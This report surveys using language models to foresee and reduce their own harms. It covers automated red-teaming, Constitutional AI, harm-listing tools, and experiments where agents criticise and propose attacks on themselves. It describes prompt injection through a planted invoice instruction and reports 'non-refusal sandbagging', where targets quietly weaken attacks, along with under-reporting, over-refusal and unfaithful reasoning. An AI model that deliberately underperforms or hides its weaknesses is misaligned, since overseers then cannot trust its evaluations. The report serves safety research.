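# Using an AI System to Anticipate and Reduce Its Own Misuse and Unintended Harms

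## What it means to use a model to foresee and reduce its own harms

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Current models also write software, search the web and operate other programs on a user's behalf. Before releasing a model, developers want to know what harm it could do, and since about 2022 they have used language models to help find out. A model can list ways people might misuse it, write attacks on a copy of itself, and draft training examples or filters meant to stop those attacks.

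Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses the model to cause, such as when a swindler has it write letters to his victims. Unintended harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user meant to cause, such as when an assistant told to tidy a shared folder deletes the only copy of a contract. Guidance on one kind may not cover the other. For example, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. This report calls the model whose misuse or unintended harm is at issue the "concerning model", to distinguish it from other models that often help to examine it.

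### Origins in 2022

Red-teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find faults the owner can fix. At first, people did most of the red-teaming of language models by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated it by having a language model write the attacks. The attacker and the target chatbot were both Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, given different prompts. The attacker wrote half a million questions, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, 18,444 in all, to be offensive. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported a large effort with human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. At Anthropic's request, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to say harmful things, and by their own rating they succeeded about 35% of the time.

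In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, used a model to make its own answers less harmful. They gave an assistant trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, then instructed it to criticise its reply against a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this for several rounds, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the final versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harm in further training. People still judged helpfulness and supplied the principles, of which there were only about ten.

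### Four tasks

These projects involve listing possible harms, attacking the system, diagnosing why an attack failed or succeeded, and building the mitigation. These jobs call for different skills, so a model may do well at one and badly at another.

The first step is to list the possible harms, ideally before anyone trains the model. NIST recommends that developers keep a set of "threat profiles", each naming who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the points in that chain where the model would help, and the resulting harm. Unintended harm is harder to list, because the people who suffer it may never use the system. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that helps a doctor take notes. The patient, the family and the insurer all have a stake in it, though none of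 them is a user. They concede that naming all such people can seem intractable. A language model will produce a long list in seconds, but it is hard to tell at this stage whether the list is any good, because there is nothing yet to test it against.

An attack either works or doesn't. In Perez and colleagues' setup, an attack model writes an input *x*, the target replies with *y*, and a classifier *r(x, y)* predicts whether *y* is harmful. The results give an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. (Some studies count tasks instead of attempts, which gives a higher figure when the attacker has several tries at each task.) A high rate can come mostly from one weakness. When the researchers trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every offensive reply it drew, the rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%. But the attacker was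 repeatedly exploiting the same weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

Diagnosis means finding out what the successful attacks have in common and what caused them. Perez and colleagues sorted their roughly 18,000 successful questions into 100 clusters and picked out the phrases that most often marked an offensive reply. One of these phrases led them to a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in the training text. The researchers did this work themselves with fairly ordinary statistics, and the language model had little part in it. Failed attacks need diagnosing too, because a target that withstands every attack may be safe or may only have faced a poor attacker.

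If the diagnosis is right, it points to a mitigation. A developer might delete that joke from the training text, rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions, or add a safeguard classifier, which is a model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Constitutional AI automates much of the mitigation work, because the model itself writes the better answers used in training. Anthropic later applied a similar idea to safeguard classifiers under the name Constitutional Classifiers.

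### Which model counts as "the model itself"

Using a model to foresee and reduce its own harms can mean using the same running session, another copy with the same weights (the numbers set in training), or a related model. People mix up these meanings, but the evidence for one does not apply to the others.

In the same session, the model reviews and comments on what it has just written, as in the critique step of Constitutional AI. Seeing the whole conversation helps, but anything that led the answer astray, such as a misleading instruction, is still there when the model checks its work.

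Developers can test a model by giving a copy with the same weights a fresh context and instructions to attack it. Perez and colleagues originally used this arrangement with Gopher, arguing that the problems a model has and the problems it can find should largely overlap. In one of their tests, the attacker asked for the email address of a particular organisation or person, and the target had memorised that address from its training text. An attacker with different training might never have asked. Outsiders can't easily copy the method because they lack the weights and companies limit how many requests they can send.

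A related model may be a copy with extra training for attack or filtering, a smaller version, or a predecessor that developers use to harden its successor. Developers can easily move from using the model itself to using a related one. Once the DeepMind team had trained Gopher further on its own successful questions, its weights had changed, so the attacker was no longer the same model as the target. Their classifier was a related model from the start, a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher trained to spot offensive remarks. Even Constitutional AI involves related models, because one model writes the revisions and a different one learns from them.

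Most published work seems to use a related model, though this is not based on a count. A model prepared for the public has usually learned to refuse the kind of tasks an attacker must perform, so developers train a specialist, such as the attack model GPT-Red. Even if the specialist is excellent, its success is weak evidence that an ordinary model can catch its own mistakes during a conversation.

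### Two alternatives, and what each must know in advance

The older method uses people as the attackers. A human red team needs a goal and enough expertise to recognise when it has met that goal. NIST recommends deciding the goal, the expertise needed and a measure of success beforehand, and comparing the team's time and resources with those of a real attacker.

Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to make the assistant behave badly but deliberately left "harmful" undefined, hoping that loose instructions would encourage invention. The resulting data had gaps, since even a red team of hundreds mostly finds what its members already know how to look for. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious programs, though they had been trained partly on Python code. In informal testing, the researchers found a type of attack missing from the whole dataset, in which the tester asks the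 model to play a malevolent character. The attacks were also hard to grade. Some workers asked about explosives or drugs, where only a specialist could have judged the answers, and when other people reread a sample of the transcripts, they agreed only poorly to fairly on which attacks had worked.

Capability restriction instead lowers risk by keeping an ability out of a model or limiting its use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats these as separate categories. Developers can filter the training data to keep an ability out, or try to make a trained model unlearn it. They can also limit its use by verifying users, granting different levels of access, or restricting which other systems the model may operate.

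If a model really lacks a dangerous ability, clever prompting can't draw it out, so nobody has to foresee the attack. The developer instead has to know which ability is dangerous, and then which texts give rise to it or which users to trust with it. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the texts are hard to identify because the biology that lets a model assist with vaccine development may also help someone with bad intentions, and because a model can develop a worrying ability by combining pieces of information that each passed the filter.

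Automated red-teaming still requires foresight, because however many attacks a model writes, they reveal only the failures its classifier can recognise. As Perez and colleagues remark, a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

### The same assistant, three ways

Suppose a small firm installs an assistant that reads the office email and can pay bills. One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material a model reads to make it act against its user. For example, a stranger could hide text in an invoice instructing the assistant to send the money to a new account. This is misuse, even though the firm isn't the one misusing the assistant. The assistant could also cause harm that no one intended, such as paying the same bill twice because a supplier sent a reminder.

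A developer who uses the model on itself would begin by describing what the assistant can do and asking the model what could go wrong and for whom. With luck, the model lists both dangers and perhaps a third that nobody had considered, such as the assistant replying to a job applicant with the salary file attached. Next, a second copy of the model simulates the people who email the assistant. It writes several thousand emails to a test mailbox connected to a pretend bank, and an attack succeeds if pretend money reaches an account that isn't in the ledger. Suppose forty attacks succeed. A model reads those emails and suggests that nearly all of them arrived inside an existing conversation with a known supplier, where the assistant seems to treat quoted text as instructions. Somebody should test that explanation, for instance by sending the same words in a fresh email. If it holds up, the model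 drafts new training examples, or a rule that a person must always approve changed bank details. The developer then reruns the attacks along with a few hundred ordinary invoices, because a fix that blocks those invoices has caused over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of legitimate requests.

A human red team might consist of an accountant and someone who has investigated invoice fraud, with a week to move a small sum to an unlisted account. They would try dozens of approaches, while the model tried thousands. But they know how offices work, so they might wait until the manager is on holiday, or send a routine, genuine-looking invoice a month ahead to establish the account. They probably wouldn't find the double payment, because their task was to steal money.

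Under capability restriction, the assistant may prepare payments that a person must release, or it may pay only suppliers on an approved list. The list blocks the hidden instruction, however well the stranger words it, as long as the assistant can't alter the list. The drawback is that new suppliers aren't paid until somebody adds them. The double payment still goes through because that supplier is approved, and the salary file still goes out because the developer restricted payments but didn't consider email. Removing knowledge about payments from the model would be pointless here, because the danger comes from what the assistant is allowed to do, and how to pay a bill is common knowledge. When the knowledge itself is dangerous, as it can be in biology, developers face a serious choice between filtering data and limiting access.

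The firm can use both. An approved list, combined with an automated attacker that tests whatever the list leaves open, seems better to me than either alone, and developers generally combine measures.

### What attracts developers and what worries critics

The most obvious reason to use a model for this work is scale. A developer's attack model can run for as long as the developer can pay for computing power, and it can run before release, when faults are easier to fix. Cost matters almost as much. Ganguli and colleagues called their fully manual method expensive and possibly slow, while Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harm, which numbered in the tens of thousands in earlier methods, with that short list of principles. A subtler reason is that a person who misuses a model relies on its skills, so a tester with the same skills ought to be able to find roughly what that person could.

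Critics worry that if the attacking model and its target learned from the same text, they may share blind spots. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a biased attack model will favour some topics over others, and that a flawed classifier can miss whole types of failure, so the test finds no problem where one exists. A model trained hard to be harmless may also refuse to write attacks or even discuss them, which leaves part of the testing undone.

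A model might also under-report its own weaknesses because training rewarded it for appearing safe or, more worryingly, because it has aims that honest reporting would hinder. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI could help supervise very capable systems, provided that the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and that the supervisor itself stays aligned with what its developers intend. They also warned that handing supervision to AI automates more of the decisions and may well make them harder to see.

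## Studies in which language models list possible harms before release

Most research on listing harms comes from the field of human-computer interaction, and the best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built tools that used a language model to suggest harms, showed them to people who design or vet AI products, and counted and graded the results. The models were GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the small Mistral-7B. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so their scores are outdated, but the method has changed much less.

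### From a product description to a ranked list

If you ask a model directly how people might use a technology, it tends to give the best-known answers, so the tools break the question into steps. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the steps with an imaginary example in which the only English teacher at a poor school writes a prompt that makes a language model comment on her students' essays. The Farsight tool is a plug-in for the window where she writes that prompt.

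The model first summarises what the developer's product does, and the developer corrects the summary. The model then proposes ways people might use the product and sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine or law, for instance) and misuses. For each use, it lists the people affected and a harm to each. One intended use is helping teachers give feedback on student writing. Students may then feel that they no longer get personal feedback, and teachers may lose their jobs. One misuse might be a student resubmitting an essay until the tool has in effect written it.

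Finally, the model assigns each harm to a category and the teacher rates its severity. She deletes the harm about lost jobs, which she finds irrelevant, and adds that checking the machine's comments may take longer than marking the essays. Every harm on the final list involves a specific person and situation, which makes it easier to dispute than a general warning about bias.

An earlier tool, AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which Buçinca and colleagues published in 2023, starts from failures. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) report in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* that the user describes a system and supplies problematic behaviours, which GPT-3 helps turn into vignettes, short stories about what could happen to the people involved. For the essay tool, the behaviour might be marking down correct but unusual English, and the vignette might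 follow a student who has just moved to a new country.

Researchers can also start from a technology, before anyone has a product in mind. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition by filling in five blanks: the domain, the purpose, the capability, who runs the system and who is subject to it. To elicit less obvious uses, they gave it 46 domains, 40 of them drawn from the EU AI Act and its amendments. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and dismissed eight of them as unrealistic, including one that used facial recognition to find plant diseases. A second prompt told the model to act as an experienced judge, supplied the text of the Act and asked it to classify each use under it. The model classed 10 as prohibited, 66 as high risk and 62 as limited or low risk.

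Ranking the harms is the weakest step. Farsight leaves the user to judge severity, and ExploreGen uses the risk tiers from a law. Neither estimates how likely a harm is. Farsight does show a warning symbol based on the number of news reports of past AI failures whose text resembles the user's prompt, but a harmless prompt can resemble many of these reports.

### What people gained from the tools

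Buçinca and colleagues evaluated AHA! by interviewing responsible-AI researchers. Interviews can show whether specialists find the output useful, but not whether it is better than another method's. Wang and colleagues ran a comparison with 42 people at Google, half of them software engineers.

Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then examined a classifier for toxic text with one of three aids: Farsight, a cut-down version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with an academic taxonomy of harms. Afterwards they listed the harms of an article summariser, again unaided. The 14 people who had used Farsight now found 2.42 more harms on average than at the start, and the 14 who had used the cut-down version found 3.00 more. The guide's users found 0.14 fewer. (Wang and colleagues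 describe the full tool as more effective than the cut-down one on every measure, which doesn't fit these figures.)

At the start of the session, most participants reasoned from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use the feature and for what, and those who had used Farsight in particular paid more attention to bystanders and to harms that follow from other harms.

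Participants listed about four more harms while using the tools than with the guide, but that figure includes harms that the model wrote and participants only selected. The gain when participants worked unaided is better evidence, though it comes from a single test minutes after the training.

Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had produced them. They found no significant difference between the tools and the guide. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the number of harms rose while their quality held steady. But the raters barely agreed with one another, averaging 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three of them scored the likelihood of the harm "If the summary is wrong, journalists' reputation might be harmed" at 1, 4 and 3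 out of 4. With so little agreement, a difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

Herdel and colleagues had a similar problem. They recruited 25 practitioners (12 developers and 13 people who check compliance with regulations) and had no comparison group. The compliance experts' majority vote matched GPT-4's legal classification 94.5% of the time. However, the experts saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before giving their own answers, and agreement among them was only moderate. Herdel and colleagues concede that participants may have defaulted to the label they were shown. For one use, identifying suspects in recorded video, two experts wanted to raise the model's "high risk" label to "prohibited", while the third wanted to lower it to limited or low risk.

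GPT-4 had placed 55% of the uses in the Act's top two tiers, but the developers, who did not see the classifications, thought most of the uses were only slightly or moderately risky for society. The difference is probably partly because the developers underrate the risks and partly because the Act's tiers measure something other than what people mean by risk.

### Which harms the models name, and which they miss

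Allaham and Diakopoulos studied coverage of harms without participants. They collected news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries and used GPT-3.5 to extract from each article a neutral description of the technology and the negative impacts mentioned, which gave 37,689 pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Mistral-7B on most of these pairs, training them further to produce an impact when given a description. They compared these models with GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were only given an instruction. Each of the four models wrote one harm for each of 514 descriptions.

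The instruction-following models readily named economic harms and privacy violations. Economic harms, such as lost jobs, made up 25% of GPT-4's answers and 33% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's, compared with 10% of the news sample. Harms that the researchers classed as societal, including disinformation, deepfakes, fraud and bias, made up 42% of the news sample but only about a quarter of each model's answers. This gap is relevant to misuse because much of the societal category consists of people using AI against other people.

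GPT-4's lists omitted the categories covering the difficulty of telling AI-generated content from real content and the safety of autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars. Mistral-7B-Instruct's lists also omitted the category on AI-generated content, along with governance failures, such as nobody being accountable for how a system works. The fine-tuned models' lists covered all ten categories.

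The gaps on autonomous systems and AI-generated content may reflect how few harms each model was asked for. These categories account for only about 6 and 10 of the 514 news items, and each model could give only one answer per description. A model that always names the most prominent harm will miss the rare ones, and asking it for ten harms might have filled the gap. The shortfall on governance is harder to explain this way, because the news sample had about 37 such items, compared with 4 from GPT-4 and none from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

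Fine-tuning also had drawbacks. About 15% of the fine-tuned GPT-3's answers and 9% of the fine-tuned Mistral's weren't negative impacts. Of the answers that were, the researchers rated 91% and 96% very plausible, compared with 99% for GPT-4. For a description of Neuralink's brain implant, they rated GPT-4's answer that hackers might read private thoughts very plausible, but the fine-tuned Mistral's answer of mind control only somewhat plausible. A comparison of four models offers only a hint, but graders who reward plausibility may be favoring familiar harms. Developers most need help with the unfamiliar ones.

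News coverage leaves out some harms, and a model trained on it will leave them out too. Allaham and Diakopoulos found nothing in their categories about alienation or people's loss of control over their own lives, both of which appear in the academic literature. Coverage also changes over time. In a follow-up, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos extracted 47,731 negative impacts from articles published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Societal risks were again the most common, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risk was one of six main categories, though it had rarely appeared in the earlier sample, which ended in mid-2023. The proportions also varied with the outlet's political leaning, so the harms a model lists will depend on which articles its developer chooses for training.

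Safety training may cause a different kind of omission. Herdel and colleagues warn that a model's built-in guardrails may make it too cautious to describe risky, unusual uses. GPT-4's list covered all but three of the 75 uses of facial recognition that they had gathered from 97 articles. One of the three was smart glasses that display the name and social-media activity of whoever the wearer looks at. There is no evidence that guardrails caused the omission, and the articles present the glasses as an aid to remembering faces. But the glasses would also be very useful to a stalker, so one would hope to see them on the list.

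### Whether anyone changed a design

There is little evidence that listing possible harms leads developers to change their products. Participants in the Farsight study volunteered fixes for the toxicity classifier, such as letting people appeal when it removed their posts or having a human review its decisions. One said they would reconsider whether to keep developing the feature at all. But the researchers had assigned these features for the exercise, so no participant had a real product to change. The worked example in which a teacher abandons her essay tool is fictional.

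Several participants complained that the tool listed harms without suggesting what to do about them. One said, "I feel like it's kind of adding anxiety to me." Another argued that people have a limited "empathy quota" and a long list might use it up on minor problems. Wang and colleagues replied that they had left out mitigation because it remains an open research problem, and they later added links to safety resources for users who export their lists.

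Herdel and colleagues found that the way companies divide work can make these lists less useful. Compliance experts liked having 138 uses to browse, because thinking about unexpected uses is part of their job. Developers usually work on a use that someone else has chosen, and one of them called thinking about risk "more of an afterthought". Another found the list's length overwhelming. A better list won't help much if the person who reads it can't change the design.

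*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) uses memorable stories to engage practitioners who think responsible AI (RAI) is irrelevant to their work. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) adds GPT-4.1 to a team's shared digital whiteboard as another participant in the brainstorm. Its prompt calls for one risk at a time, in under ten words, including how the harm comes about. The prompt gives "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. A developer can act on the second, for instance by testing the product with a set of such names. This approach seems more promising than producing longer lists.

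### Plausible harms and harms that happen

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk, terms that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a swimming pool. The harm is what happens if a non-swimmer falls into deep water. The risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. Language models are good at describing hazards and the harms that might follow. The studies above mostly measured whether those descriptions were plausible and varied, neither of which shows how likely or severe the harms are.

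Plausibility is an easy standard to meet. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, the researchers rated none of the harms listed by the four models implausible. Almost any harm is conceivable for a widely used product, so a list of plausible harms could still omit a failure that later injures somebody.

The comparisons with outside evidence do not measure foresight either. GPT-4 covered 96% of the uses of facial recognition in the literature, but that literature existed before the model was trained, and GPT-4 may well have been trained on much of it. Herdel and colleagues think that even the 16 uses they could not find in three million research papers probably came from the press or social media. The news sample also mixes harms that had occurred with harms that somebody predicted. An article saying that chatbots might displace workers counts as an economic impact whether or not anyone lost a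 job.

To test foresight properly, researchers would save the model's list before release, wait a year or two, and then count the listed harms that occurred, the listed harms that didn't, and the harms that occurred but weren't on it. They would also need a comparison list written by people with the same product description and the same amount of time. None of the experiments above does this. Running the test on an old product doesn't work well unless the model's training ended before the product's problems became public.

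*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares companies' published statements about AI risk with 1,901 AI incidents. It labels both with the same scheme: who suffers, the type of harm, the type of risk, and whether the harm arises from the system's capability, from people's interaction with it or from society at large. The scheme also records whether a company is describing its own AI or somebody else's. The same labels would work on a list of harms written by a language model, where this last distinction would also matter because a warning about AI in general is a poor forecast about a particular product.

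Incident databases draw heavily on news reports, so harms that journalists never hear about would look like false alarms in this test. Harms that the developer read about on the list and prevented would also look like false alarms, so the most useful warnings would count against the list. Evaluators could avoid this second problem by recording which items the developer acted on and scoring those separately.

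The researchers can partly answer these criticisms, because they never set out to forecast harms. Herdel and colleagues say they wanted output good enough to help practitioners think, not a complete list or a final classification. Allaham and Diakopoulos likewise say such tools should support human anticipation, not replace it. Wang and colleagues go further and doubt that a single correct rating of a harm always exists, since what counts as severe depends on who you are. They would like to recruit raters from the groups a product affects. This is a fair defence of the tools as aids to brainstorming, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide which five of two hundred harms to spend money on. The first two teams also warn that users may mistake the list for a complete one.

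Other studies try to tie the list to harms that have already occurred. *RiskLens* (2026), which uses documented incidents to evaluate other systems, groups Farsight in this tradition with BLIP, a tool that collects and summarises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. A past incident proves that a harm can happen, but its relevance to a new product is harder to establish. Farsight's users rated its panel of past incidents below its other features because the articles were often only loosely related to their product and took time to read.

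### When the product is the model itself

In nearly all of this work, a general model assesses someone else's product or technology. The closest thing to self-examination is in the ethics statement of Allaham and Diakopoulos's paper. They had GPT-4 describe the use of language models to anticipate harms, based on their abstract, and then had GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Mistral each list five negative impacts of that use. GPT-4 listed biased training data and over-reliance on the models, which the paper already discussed, and a possible loss of public trust in decisions influenced by AI. Mistral's list included the risk that such models may describe harms with no basis in reality. This criticism applied to Mistral, but the model could have produced it from general knowledge about language models, without any insight into itself.

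The step-by-step questioning, which moves from uses to people to harms, should also work for a developer examining its own model, and it should have the same effect on the staff who take part. Listing the uses is much harder for a general model, though. The essay tool's harms follow from its single purpose, whereas a general model can write essays, software, legal letters and love letters, so its description rules out almost nothing. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study in which teams filled in existing assessment forms, included both kinds of product: a general-purpose video chatbot and a version fine-tuned to interview job applicants. It is obvious who might be harmed by the interview version, starting with the applicants. With the general-purpose chatbot, the developer has to choose which uses to examine, and that choice largely determines which harms it finds.

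A new model also has no track record. Farsight can look up incidents involving similar products, and GPT-4 could draw on years of writing about facial recognition. But a model's training text ends before its own release, so it contains reports about earlier models and none about the model itself. Those reports may be enough for a model that resembles its predecessors, but a model with a new ability will tend to list the old risks.

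Guardrails also matter more when a model lists its own possible harms. A cautious model may omit little when it lists the harms of an essay tool, but it may leave out criminal uses when it lists its own. Nobody can complete one of NIST's threat profiles without knowing what the model can do.

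## Experiments on how well a model diagnoses its own weaknesses

Researchers can quickly check a model's diagnosis of its own weaknesses, whereas finding out whether a list of possible harms was right can take years. When a model explains why an attack on it failed, researchers can revise the attack accordingly and see whether it now works. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) used this test in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* on AI agents, which are models that operate other software to carry out tasks. The agents were good at explaining why attacks on them had failed but mostly bad at writing better ones.

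### Criticising an attack and proposing the next one

Automated red-teaming usually runs in a loop. The target receives an attack *x*, and a record *τ* is kept of what it read, wrote and did. A judge decides whether the attack reached its goal. If it didn't, a critic uses the record to produce a criticism, *c* = *C*(*τ*), and a proposer uses the attack and the criticism to produce the next attack, *x′* = *P*(*x*, *c*). Kang and colleagues reset the test environment after each attempt and continued until an attack worked or the attempts ran out.

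Earlier work often treated criticism and proposal as a single job. Suppose the office assistant receives an invoice containing a prompt injection, and no money is sent. The assistant may have recognised the trick, or it may never have opened the attachment, and the attacker needs to revise the invoice differently in each case. Criticism only requires looking back to find out which happened, while proposal requires writing the next invoice, which is intended to cause harm.

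Kang and colleagues assigned each job, criticising and proposing, either to the target's own session (the running conversation in which the attack had just failed) or to a separate session of the same model. They tried three arrangements. In the first, separate sessions did both jobs. In the second, the target criticised and a separate session proposed, with access to the criticism but not to the rest of the target's session. In the third, the target did both.

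The tasks came from DTap-Bench, a set of simulated business systems covering telecoms, office workflows, customer records and coding. Some attacks were direct misuse, with a malicious instruction from the user, and others were prompt injections. The judge inspected the simulated system after each run and counted an attack as successful only if it had changed or extracted what it was meant to. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro in one framework (the software that connects a model to its tools) and GPT-5.1 in two. The table shows the share of tasks in which an attack succeeded.

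| | Outsiders criticise and propose | Target criticises, outsider proposes | Target criticises and proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All tasks** | 57.3% | 63.2% | 46.2% |
| **Direct misuse, all systems** | 73.1% | 76.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 42.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.7% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 80.5% | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| **Prompt injection, all systems** | 49.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% |
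| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 26.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 55.5% | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 56.8% | 61.4% | 42.7% |

The success rate rose by 5.9 percentage points when the target criticised itself, but fell by 17 points when it also wrote the next attack. Self-criticism helped more against prompt injection than against direct misuse. This makes sense because a prompt injection can fail at any of several points, and the final result may not show where.

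GPT-5.1 fits the description "poor proposer" better than Gemini does. Under prompt injection, Gemini lost only 1.7 points when it took over the proposing, and it did far better doing both jobs than the all-outsider arrangement did. Kang and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.5 on a subset of tasks. The mixed arrangement did best in every setting, but on direct misuse GPT-5.5 doing both jobs beat the all-outsider arrangement in both frameworks (59.3% against 56.0%, and 62.3% against 57.4%).

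The paper doesn't report the number of tasks, the number of attempts allowed or whether the researchers repeated the runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a 5.9-point gain could be luck. Its detailed results for telecoms and for workflows are also identical, presumably because of a copying error. Results for narrow categories went in both directions. For GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, self-criticism raised the success rate of direct attacks meant to take over telecoms accounts from 57.1% to 95.2%, but lowered that of prompt injections aimed at improper refunds from 61.9% to 28.6%. The overall gain appears in all six combinations of system and attack type, which is better evidence than the results for any one category.

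### Why the target makes a better critic

When an attack fails, the target's session still contains its instructions, the results its tools returned, and its reasoning (the working text a model writes before it acts). Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to this information, which an outside critic sees only if the researchers pass it on. To test this explanation, they removed the reasoning from the session before asking for a criticism, kept the rest of the history, and had an outsider do the proposing.

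Success fell every time. For Claude Opus 4.7, it fell from 31% to 17% on prompt injection and from 42% to 25% on direct misuse. For GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI framework, it fell from 82% to 67% and from 71% to 65%. (With the reasoning left in, GPT-5.1's rates don't match those in the main test, so the tasks were probably different.)

This advantage seems to come more from access to the model's reasoning than from self-insight. If so, an outside critic that reads the same reasoning might do just as well. Kang and colleagues don't specify exactly what their outside critic received, so their experiment can't show whether the advantage comes from being the target or from having read the target's reasoning. A developer can give any critic the full record, but an outside tester who can't see a model's reasoning may have no better option than to ask the model.

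A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their reasoning less than half the time. A critic relying on that reasoning would often have missed the real cause of the answer.

### Why the target makes a worse attacker

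Much of the drop comes from refusals. On average, the model refused on 13.9% of tasks when an outsider proposed the attack and 47.8% when the target had to write it. The change varied widely. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw went from almost no refusals to 84%, while Gemini refused on roughly 71–80% of tasks in both cases.

Refusals don't fully explain why a model does worse at attacking itself. GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI framework refused on only 3.6% of tasks when it wrote the attacks on itself, yet its success rate on direct misuse still fell by about 25 points. According to Kang and colleagues, a target may identify what needs to change and then return an attack that omits the change or weakens it. They call this "non-refusal sandbagging", where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, but they say that behaviour alone can't reveal a motive.

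They are right to be cautious, because there are more ordinary explanations. The outside proposer has a context devoted to attacking, including a history of earlier attempts. The target has to write its attack in the middle of a session full of instructions for another job, such as serving telecoms customers, and models often do worse when they switch tasks in a cluttered context. Safety training may also have left the target with a habit of softening harmful text, which doesn't require a plan to protect anything. A useful control would be to ask the same session to improve an equally intricate but harmless instruction. If the result was also weak, the harmfulness of the task wouldn't be the reason. If only the harmful versions were weak, that would still fit the developer's intended training against writing harmful text.

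Whatever its cause, the attacker's reluctance makes the target look safer than it is. A developer who let the target attack itself would have recorded an attack success rate of 46.2%, while the same model reached 63.2% with the jobs divided differently. Using a separate session avoids much of this distortion, as does training a specialist attacker such as GPT-Red.

### Whether a model can predict what it will do

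Because Kang and colleagues' outside critic was the same model as the target, their results don't show whether a model has any information about itself that a different model couldn't infer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *Looking Inward* with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They asked a model to predict, without writing out any reasoning, a property of its answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the answer would be an odd or even number, or whether it would favour the option that made more money. They then ran the prompt in a separate session and compared the answer with the prediction.

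Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama 3 70B's behaviour that Llama had been trained on. Llama still predicted itself with a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o, the more capable model, which suggests that its predictions depended on more than those records. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, even though that training didn't include predicting it.

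Training a model to predict its own behavior failed on longer tasks, such as predicting features of a story it would write, and didn't improve its performance on related tests of self-awareness. Both limits matter here because the harms that worry developers tend to emerge over long runs of actions, and predicting details such as the second letter of an answer doesn't help anticipate them.

Researchers also dispute what the result means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related argument, that models predict similar models best and every model is most similar to itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*,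 add that the model may work out its answer internally and read off the letter or number. That would give it access an outsider lacks, but it wouldn't mean the model monitors its own processes.

Self-prediction would save developers much work only if the model could describe its general tendencies, including how it behaves in situations nobody has thought to test, because anyone who already has a prompt can just run it. A developer might not care how the model produces a forecast, as long as it is correct.

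Newer evidence is mixed. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a specific word, such as the fifth, of an answer the model had not yet written, and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would take after reasoning about it. But the other models had no records of the behaviour of the model they were predicting to learn from, so their task was harder than that of the other models in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

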